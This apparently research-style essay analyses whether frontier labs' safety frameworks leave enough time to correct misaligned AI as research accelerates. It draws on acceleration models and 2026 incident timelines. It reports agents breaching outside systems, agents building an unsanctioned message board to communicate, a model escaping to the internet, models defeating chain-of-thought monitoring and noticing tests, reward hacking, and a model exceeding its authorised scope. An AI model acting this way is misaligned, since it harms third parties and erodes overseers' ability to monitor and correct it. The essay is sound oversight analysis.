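The other safeguards, which Google calls deployment mitigations, address misalignment more directly. They may include monitoring a model, restricting what it can do, auditing it and training it to be better aligned. Google must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must approve it. The requirements for going ahead depend on what Google plans to do next.

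| Next step for a model at a research level | Adequate security | Approved safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Further development, such as more training | Required | Not required |
| Lower-risk use inside Google | Required | Not required |
| Using the model to automate AI research | Required | Required |
| Release outside Google | Required | Required |

The third row gives researchers some protection against lost time. Google counts automating AI research as a high-risk internal deployment, so a model can't do that work until its safety case is approved. This resembles Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, except that the wait ends when Google accepts the evidence rather than on a fixed date. Version 3.0 applied the requirement to "large scale" internal deployment. The newer wording fits misalignment better because even a few copies of a model could do serious damage if they had access to its successor's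 training.

The first row is the main weakness. Google can keep making a model more capable while it works on the safety case, and capability gains use up the correction window. Suppose the review takes two months and progress runs at twice the baseline pace. If capabilities work continues as before, Google uses up four of the 24 months of baseline progress. If it keeps all AI out of capabilities research and AI was responsible for 80% of the extra speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the pace falls to 1.2 times the baseline and the review uses up 2.4 months. Google's rule would save less than those 1.6 months, since researchers could still use older models. Halting all capabilities work would use up none of the window.

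Only inadequate security could delay further development under these rules. If Google needed several months to reach security level 4, its alignment researchers might gain that time too, but only as a side effect. Google can also decide that weaker security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers use for similar models.

A model also reaches the acceleration level too late, because Google must first have used it to speed up AI development, and the safety case is supposed to come before that kind of use. Google could fix this by treating a forecast of acceleration as enough to reach the level, as Anthropic does. It could also rely on the automation level or the stealth level to trigger a review earlier.

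### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

Google DeepMind responds to the speed of progress more directly through its alert thresholds. It sets each one slightly below a critical level, and a model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The distance between the two is a safety buffer. If the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold. This applies whatever the cause of the faster progress, whether new chips or AI research.

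Google gives no formula for the buffer, but a simple one shows why speed matters. If Google assesses its models every T months and progress runs at s times the baseline pace, the buffer in months of baseline progress must be at least

B = s × T

With three months between assessments, Google needs a buffer equal to three months of progress at the baseline pace. If the pace doubled, a model could cross that buffer in six weeks, halfway to the next assessment. Google could restore the protection by testing every six weeks or by doubling the buffer to six months of baseline progress.

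A buffer of this size only ensures that Google gets a warning by the time a model reaches the critical level. If safeguards take another L months to prepare, the buffer has to be s × (T + L) for them to be ready by then. With four months of preparation, the buffer is seven months of baseline progress at the old pace and 14 months at double that pace. Google describes its alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, which suggests that it intends the smaller buffer, which only ensures a warning.

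Google also carries out a full assessment before a new model's first release outside the company, rather than on a fixed schedule, and does lighter checks on later versions. A model kept for internal use could therefore speed up research for a long time without a full assessment.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold instead. That is sensible when the original test was too easy, and Davidson also wanted companies to replace easy tests with harder ones. But outsiders would need to see the evidence to judge whether the change improved the test or just weakened the warning.

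Cybersecurity offers an example of these warnings. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. Google published its original card in February 2026, and by mid-October, nearly eight months later, it could no longer rule out that a newer model was approaching the critical level.

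Google may use its own rate of progress, as well as tests, to judge how close it is to the AI research levels. It reasons that attackers might work harder than Google to get a model to help with a weapon, but nobody is likely to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research with Google's models. Real progress is also harder for a model to disguise than a test score, since the model would have to underperform in its daily work. But this evidence arrives after some of the time to correct misalignment has passed.

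### A separate level for stealth

Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level addresses misalignment directly. A model reaches it when it can discover and use details of its own situation and get around basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The level is one of the Tracked Capability Levels, which Google introduced in version 3.1 for harm that is significant but not severe. Each tracked level marks a danger of its own, unlike an alert threshold, which warns that a model is approaching another level.

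Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment in high-risk internal uses, taking into account how the model tends to behave and how good Google's defences are. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Neither the assessments nor the safeguards depend on how fast AI is progressing.

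Version 3.0 had two levels for this danger, which Google called exploratory. The first had almost the same definition as today's stealth level. A model reached the second when Google could not detect or rule out a serious threat to human control even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google offered only further research as a safeguard for the second level, and version 3.1 omits that level. The omission makes the correction window harder to estimate, because a model that can undermine control while people watch its reasoning may be close to the point where people can no longer correct it safely.

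Version 3.1 also merged misalignment and AI research into one risk category. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, suggests that Google did this because the two pose similar threats and need similar safeguards. The commentary calls the stealth level arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but says that its definition is vague and that it is unclear which tests would determine whether a model has reached it.

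Google's division of the levels weakens the explanation that the research levels exist to protect the time to correct misalignment. If that were their main purpose, Google would have little need to define them broadly enough to include misuse and other harms, while handling misalignment at a separate, lower level. Google sees the stealth level as the point where misalignment risks may begin, and the research levels as points where these and other risks may become severe. One reason misalignment risks could become severe is that a stealthy model takes longer to catch, and faster progress makes each month of delay more harmful. Google doesn't make this connection between stealth and faster progress, and it has no stricter rule for a model that reaches both kinds of level.

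### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and published its safety findings in October. According to a summary quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company could not rule out that the model was approaching the stealth level and the critical levels for hacking and biological weapons. The summary doesn't list either research level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It says AI is automating some components of the work, but people remain involved.

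The words "end-to-end" matter because a large speedup in one component can barely speed up the whole process. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that designs algorithms, sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%.

The same article reports a more enthusiastic account from Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind. In a podcast published on 16 September, he said a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI was already becoming visible at Google, and pointed to new Gemini versions arriving every few weeks. The dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* fit his description. The card for Gemini 3.6 Flash came 63 days after the one for 3.5 Flash, and the next two versions followed after 23 and 20 days. But a company can release smaller improvements more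 often without improving faster overall. His account and the report's finding could both be right if the loop exists but is still weak.

Google's word "significant" is as hard to interpret as "substantially". Google might not consider a 1.3× speed-up significant, but it would shorten a 24-month window by more than five months. The report has a separate section on independent external testing for each of the three misuse risks, but not for its assessment of AI research. The GovAI commentary had already criticised Google for not explaining when outsiders would take part or who could block a deployment.

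The evidence on stealth is more worrying. thezvi reports that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it was being tested. It could also often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it had a reason to, though this made it worse at hard tasks. That trade-off provides some protection against evasion for now. These findings also suggest that the second level Google dropped from its framework may soon be relevant, even if Google's research has barely accelerated.

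Google was already using Argon internally when it announced the model. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that engineers used it every day for work such as debugging and designing algorithms. Ordinary debugging may not count as automating AI research, but designing algorithms for new models might, and Google doesn't explain which tasks it counts.

Less than a month after Argon, Google introduced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. On 23 November, Google DeepMind still listed no model card for Carbon. Under the framework, Google can skip a new full assessment if Carbon comes from the same foundational training run as Argon and hasn't gained abilities that would undermine the earlier conclusions. Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell whether Google relied on that exception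 or whether Carbon is closer than Argon to either research level.

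## Whether progress would keep speeding up after a threshold is crossed

When the pace of AI progress doubles, the time left to correct misalignment halves. If the pace soon doubles again, the company loses much of the remaining time while it is still responding to the first doubling. The chance of this depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one. Chan and colleagues examined this feedback in their September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, which they define as AI-driven accelerations that compress years of advances into months or less.

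### The software feedback loop

As models get better at research, they can do the work of a larger and faster research staff. They improve training methods, data and code, which leads to better models that can do still more research. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years to manufacture and install.

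The paper estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction, if models matched human experts and cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI can generate an estimated 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the daily total would cover about 20 million such runs.

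A larger workforce may not speed up progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and discoveries get harder once the easy ones have run out. The returns to research effort, r, measure whether growth in the workforce outweighs these effects. r is 1 if doubling research effort doubles the quality of AI software, and 2 if it quadruples the quality.

| Value of r | Progress once AI does all the research | Effect on the time left for correction |
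|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Gradually slows | The window lasts longer than the pace at the start suggests |
| Exactly 1 | Continues at the same pace | The window lasts as long as the pace at the start suggests |
| Above 1 | Keeps accelerating while r stays above 1 | The window closes sooner than the pace at the start suggests |

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

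Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps at a given moment, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research and E grows in proportion to A, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if r = λ/β is above 1. Computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

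### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, published by Epoch AI. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Ho and Whitfill used the number of research papers as a measure of effort and compared it with estimates of how quickly each field's software had become more efficient.

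The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% credible interval of about 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both extend below 1. On this evidence, r is probably above 1, but there is still a serious possibility that the loop fades out.

The data have other problems that the intervals don't capture. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models use but which came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of software progress, so they assumed a constant pace. Chan and colleagues add that computing power was growing rapidly at the same time. If some software gains depended on that growth, the estimates are too high for a future in which only the AI workforce grows. But most estimates could also be too low, because they leave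 out improvements made after a model's main training.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method based on OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. They used annual growth rates of about 3.7-fold for spending on compute, 2.3-fold for staff and threefold for training efficiency. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, as they estimated, these figures give r of about 0.96. This method ignores research done outside the company, so it is no more reliable than counting papers, but it puts r on the other side of the dividing line.

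### From twofold to fivefold

To estimate how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and therefore r ≈ 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.

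The pace becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. The authors round this up to nine and add the times together:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

About a year and a half after full automation, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks if nothing else slowed research down.

The same method gives the time between any two speeds. If the pace rises from a times today's to b times today's, the time in months is approximately

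T = 19 × (1/a − 1/b)

The pace would double after 9.5 months and reach fivefold 5.7 months later, at 15.2 months. Going from twofold to fourfold would take only 4.75 months, about as long as one correction cycle in the earlier example where half of the work speeds up.

The table shows how much this depends on r, with β held at 1.01. The last column gives the calendar time needed to make 24 months of baseline progress, starting when the pace has just doubled. Chan and colleagues did not publish these figures, which extend their calculation.

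| r | Time from twofold to fivefold | Time to cover the 24-month distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Never gets there | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.3 months | 9.1 months |
| 1.39 | 5.7 months | 7.3 months |
| 1.9 | 2.9 months | 4.7 months |

A company that planned on having 12 months after reaching a twofold threshold might therefore have only seven months, or fewer than five. It would have even less time if it waited for a fivefold speed-up. At an r of 1.39, it would then cover the 24-month distance in 2.9 months, compared with 4.8 if the pace stopped rising at fivefold.

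These times apply only once AI does all the research. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold while people still directed most of the work, so its next doubling could take much longer than 4.75 months. The calculation also covers only software. It measures speed against today's pace, which is already faster than the baselines in the companies' policies.

This projection may be too slow in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, and millions of new AI researchers would presumably speed up progress as soon as they began work. If full automation arrived suddenly, a company could pass both the twofold and fivefold thresholds before it had finished measuring either.

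### What could slow the loop

Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people or AI systems to design them. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest model of this limit, only the labour share of research effort benefits from automation. They put that share at about a third, which divides all their estimates of r by three, to between about 0.3 and 0.6. Any acceleration after full automation would then fade, and a twofold threshold would leave more time than the formula W = G/s implies.

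That model may be too pessimistic if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Using limited data, Chan and colleagues report that an intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether this is necessary. Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* provides evidence that it is. In his team's research, the improvements that help most at large scale also took the most computing power to find and check.

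A shortage of compute might not keep the pace of progress below the companies' thresholds. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which a number, ρ, describes how badly research suffers when labour grows and compute does not. If labour and compute start out equally important, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would multiply the pace of software progress by at most 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 when ρ is −0.2, 4 at −0.5 and 2 at −1. At −1, OpenAI's fivefold threshold would therefore be out of reach without more chips, but the ceiling at −0.2 is far above that threshold and would offer no protection. Epoch AI, which the post quotes, knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

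Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Developers increasingly have models generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. This works well where a computer can check the answer quickly, which is often possible in AI research and less often in biology.

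A shortage of data may therefore limit how widely AI improves without slowing the loop much. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes the usual assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated, and notes that the industry has narrowed its efforts to coding and AI research. If models became superhuman at research long before they were superhuman at everything else, society would have more time to prepare for some dangers. But a company would gain less time to correct a misaligned model that was already good at writing code and training its successor.

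Tasks that AI can't do would hold back the rest of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could produce a "growth spurt" instead of lasting acceleration. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, training would become only twice as efficient. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at the baseline rate, the company would make 4.5 months of baseline progress quickly and then slow down. A spurt like this might trigger a twofold threshold and still leave most of a 24-month distance to cover.

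Chan and colleagues cite work showing that automating both hardware and software research fast enough could in principle overcome the obstacles to continued acceleration. But nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation, or for how long.

Long training runs limit the loop more directly, because they take calendar time however many researchers a company has. The largest can last three months or more, so fewer than two could finish back to back in the 5.7 months between twofold and fivefold acceleration. To accelerate that quickly, a company would have to improve models without fully retraining them, make training much shorter, or get very large gains from each run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that runs could keep getting shorter, since better algorithms have already made training and experiments more efficient. Chan and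 colleagues think it is unclear how far this can go.

### A loop that can't yet sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating AI without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply the return to research (r) by how much research effort increases when models become more capable, and by how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

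The calculation uses a value of 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. It bases the effect of algorithms on capability on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

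The paper estimates the actual increase in productivity at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI was speeding up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. Research also depends on compute, so a fourfold gain in staff productivity would raise total research effort less than fourfold.

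The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than it looks. The 9% estimate is an average over more than a year in which the benefit from each new point was probably growing. The 15% requirement also assumes that r is 1. It falls to 11% with Chan and colleagues' average r of 1.39, and to 8%, which is below the estimate, with an r of 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

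A weaker loop can still take a company past its threshold, as long as the company keeps adding staff and chips at a steady rate. If each gain in software produces a further gain half as large, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) approaches 2, so software progress eventually runs at twice the pace it would have without the loop. If each further gain is 80% as large as the last, the total approaches 5. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, with r at 1, each point on the index adds about 7.5% to research effort in the first case and 12% in the second.

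In this simple extension of the model, the loop could strengthen from 7.5% to 12% per point, and the pace of software progress could gradually rise from twofold to fivefold, without the loop ever becoming self-sustaining. Staff surveys are far too imprecise to tell 7.5% from 12%. A company that waited for evidence of a runaway loop could therefore lose most of its time to correct misalignment without ever finding that evidence.

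There is evidence that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But more use of AI doesn't prove that it produces proportionally more discoveries, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may quickly exhaust the improvements it can find alone.

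Political opposition could also reduce the supply of new computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local resistance got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. A company can't count on such delays when it chooses a threshold, because the computing power it already has may be enough to keep the feedback loop going.

### Generation time

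In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University argues that most models of this feedback leave out an important limit, the time a company needs to design, train and test a better AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls this the generation time. Most models omit it because they treat improvement as continuous, although AI advances in steps.

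The difference matters most at extreme speeds. In Chan and colleagues' equation, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, although they acknowledge that real constraints make this impossible. Ord proves that if every generation takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by any fixed date, however large the gain from each generation. That would require generations to keep getting shorter quickly enough. For example, if the first took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years.

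Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall towards zero. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research, settle at a much faster but steady rate, and eventually slow as it approached a limit. How far progress can speed up after a threshold is crossed then depends on the shortest possible generation time. Suppose people need six months to produce each generation, and every generation brings the same proportional improvement. If AI can shorten this to three months but no further, the pace settles at twice the original, and a company that has crossed Anthropic's threshold will get no faster. If AI can shorten it to one month, the pace reaches six times the original.

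A minimum generation time limits the number of steps, but each step could still be large. Ord warns that bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. Two large jumps in six months may be worse for correcting misalignment than six small ones that add up to the same progress, because researchers see fewer intermediate models in which a problem might first appear.

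Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about later progress, because early acceleration can fade and a weak loop can strengthen. An r above 1 is therefore evidence, but not proof, of further acceleration, and the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate is only limited reassurance. A company that has just doubled its pace can't tell from its own recent data how long it will stay at that speed. Ord suggests requiring developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop was getting shorter.

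Even a loop that fades could use up the correction window. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a technical note on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in which full automation produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year with no additional computing power, even though r is only 0.7. This is a second-hand account of one model, and the result depends on the note's other assumptions. At that average pace, AI research would cover the 24-month distance in about seven months. Ord likewise considers a steady tenfold speed-up dangerous even without further acceleration, and at that pace research would cover the same distance in 2.4 months.

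## How long the 2026 agent incidents took to detect and correct

The argument from lost time depends on how long a correction cycle takes, which the earlier examples assumed to be six months. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The dates of these and similar incidents provide a check on that assumption.

The table shows when each incident happened and when the company noticed it, told others and fixed the immediate problem. A dash means the date is still unclear.

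| Incident | Happened | Detected | Disclosed | Contained or repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September | New test safeguards by 31 August |
| Three breaches by other Claude models | From April | After 23 July | 30 July | New test safeguards by 31 August |
| Google's incident | May | By September | September | — |
| OpenAI agents access a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurer | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | — |
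| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, attributed 20 July | 21 July | Test blocked by 20 July, last known copy of the model family shut down 29 July |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | Fixes made by 1 October |

Disclosure dates are a poor guide to when companies detected incidents. OpenAI knew about the Medicare access in August but reported it on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. Google confirmed its incident in September, three to five months after it happened, but its engineers may have noticed much sooner.

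### Early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach to its own agents nine days after it began, which suggests it detected the breach quickly, but the behaviour behind the breach was already two months old. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Other agents found it and turned the server into a message board.

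In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who later handled an incident on that server did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a hacking test and using the board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop, and the breach began two weeks later.

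Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on these signs. Someone at OpenAI had seen the behaviour about eight weeks before the company attributed the breach. Much of the delay therefore came from people not passing on the evidence or not recognising its importance, and faster AI research alone would not fix that.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company already had such monitors but did not run them on this test. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The result may overstate how well the current system works, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying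 this incident, and the next problem may look different.

### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and found three breaches. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. He saw no sign that the company's own systems would ever have detected any of them.

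Once Anthropic looked, it found and disclosed three breaches within a week. Most of the three months had therefore passed before anyone looked, so the delay is little evidence of how hard the breaches were to find. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that included the January breach, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

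Anthropic discovered the January breach roughly seven months after it happened. By then, the company had released the final version of the model involved, Opus 4.6, as well as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic has studied this breach less closely than the others, partly because it involved an early version of an older model with a significantly different mix of training tasks. A slow discovery can leave researchers with little reason to correct the model they are investigating, even though its successors may have the same problem in another form.

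All four Claude breaches happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, which had left internet access open by mistake, although the prompts told Claude it had none. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about a similar mistake, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Casar's letter also names Irregular in connection with Anthropic's tests, so these cases may share a cause and should not count as independent measurements. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

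The sample is small and excludes incidents that nobody has found yet, which are the slowest to detect. This makes detection look faster than it is. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the cases with detailed public timelines are a small fraction of the total. They are probably also among the most serious, and companies can assign more people to a serious breach than to a subtle problem with a model's reasoning.

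### Stopping the agents

Containment was much faster than detection. On 19 July, an alert reached OpenAI just after noon UTC, and responders began stopping the hacking test about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down all work using the model family responsible. But they found another copy from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert, even though teams across the company had joined the response.

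OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this works as planned, a response that took most of an afternoon in July would take about an hour.

But containing an incident doesn't correct the tendencies that led to it. After the message board caused an outage in early July, OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access on 8 July and built a new board the same day. The model still tended to look for outside help when it was stuck on a task.

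### What changed during the pauses

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, mostly reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What the company paused | Length | What changed before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, attacks by testers on its own defences |
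| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests to gather evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL tasks | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A classifier (an automated detector) to catch escape attempts |
| OpenAI: RL and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Software fixes, tighter network limits, better monitoring and shutdown systems |

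The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India dated the escape to 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*), which means it began on the day of the escape. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) instead dates the decision to pause to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer. Some work may have stopped before the full pause.

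If OpenAI's count is right, it responded within about a day, whereas its response to the first sighting in May took about eight weeks. That would be a large improvement in detection. But another escape so soon after the August repairs suggests that two weeks was not enough to find every gap. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws.

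Outside checking took longer than either pause. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that training had already been running for three weeks.

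The pauses mainly gave engineers time to improve security and monitoring. OpenAI did gather evidence of alignment before restarting its largest run, but only from a few weeks of smaller tests. Every pause of known length was shorter than the three months a large training run can take.

OpenAI also delayed a product for reasons closer to misalignment. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By then, OpenAI had known about similar behaviour in the Hugging Face agents for ten weeks and had been developing training to keep models within their original task and permissions. GPT-6.1 may have been too far along to benefit fully from this work. Shelving the release does not by itself slow capabilities work inside the company.

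### Changing how the models behave

Anthropic's assessment of its breaches shows how much longer this part of correction can take. When Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, it thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation. Researchers reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had recklessly pursued their tasks. If Anthropic had stopped at its first diagnosis, it might have fixed the test environments without changing the models.

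Several weeks of investigation did not reveal a single root cause, but Anthropic found that newer models behaved better. In a simulated version of the most serious breach, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is substantial progress, but the correction is incomplete. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so researchers can't be sure what the models would do in a real one.

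Opus 5 came out in July, too soon for a review that began on July 23 to have affected it much. Anthropic suspects that the model's improvement came from earlier changes to training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing RL tasks faster than it could check them. Automated reviewers flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each one. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as reward hacking, where a model earns rewards without doing the work properly. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings.

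This is direct evidence that faster development can slow correction by giving people more to check. To test whether flawed tasks mattered, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's public models misbehaved less. The result supports Anthropic's suspicion that flawed training tasks were a cause, though the company does not think they were the only one.

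Correction can be much quicker if researchers catch a problem during training. In February, they noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. They discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits. But this behaviour was visible and had a clear starting point. OpenAI did not discover until it reviewed its records after the breach that unauthorised communication between agents had also increased during training.

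### An estimate of correction time

No 2026 incident has dates for every stage of correction, from noticing a disposition to showing that it is gone, so a rough estimate has to combine stages from different cases.

| Stage | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 months | 3 months | OpenAI's first message-board note to the July alert; Anthropic's April breach to its July review |
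| Diagnosis | 1 month | 1.5 months | OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigations |
| Changes to training | 1 month | 3 months | Anthropic's April freeze; a large training run |
| Outside check | 2 months | 2 months | METR's initial eight-week agreement to investigate Anthropic's breaches |
| Total | 6 months | 9.5 months | |

The six months assumed earlier is therefore at the optimistic end of this range. In the 24-month example, a twofold speed-up leaves time for two cycles at the shorter estimate and only 1.3 at the longer. A fivefold speed-up doesn't leave enough time for even one cycle at the shorter estimate.

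These totals could be too high because companies can overlap the stages, such as by changing some training tasks while they are still investigating. Detection also seems to be improving quickly. If monitoring caught a problem on the first day, the cycle would fall to between 4 and 6.5 months. The totals could also be too low because they leave out the seven months it took to detect the January breach and include only one attempt at retraining. The newer Claude models' 30% rate suggests that developers may need several attempts. Future AI could speed up some of this work, but it could also make misbehaviour harder to find.

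Companies now produce models much faster than they can complete such a correction cycle. Anthropic's recent internal models arrived roughly every six weeks, and at that rate the company would train four to seven more during a single correction. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra a month or two after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A pause of 11 days or two weeks fits between releases like these and is long enough to repair a server or add a monitor. A model trained six weeks after researchers discover a problem may include a promising fix, but they will not yet know whether it works.

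## Whether automated alignment research keeps pace

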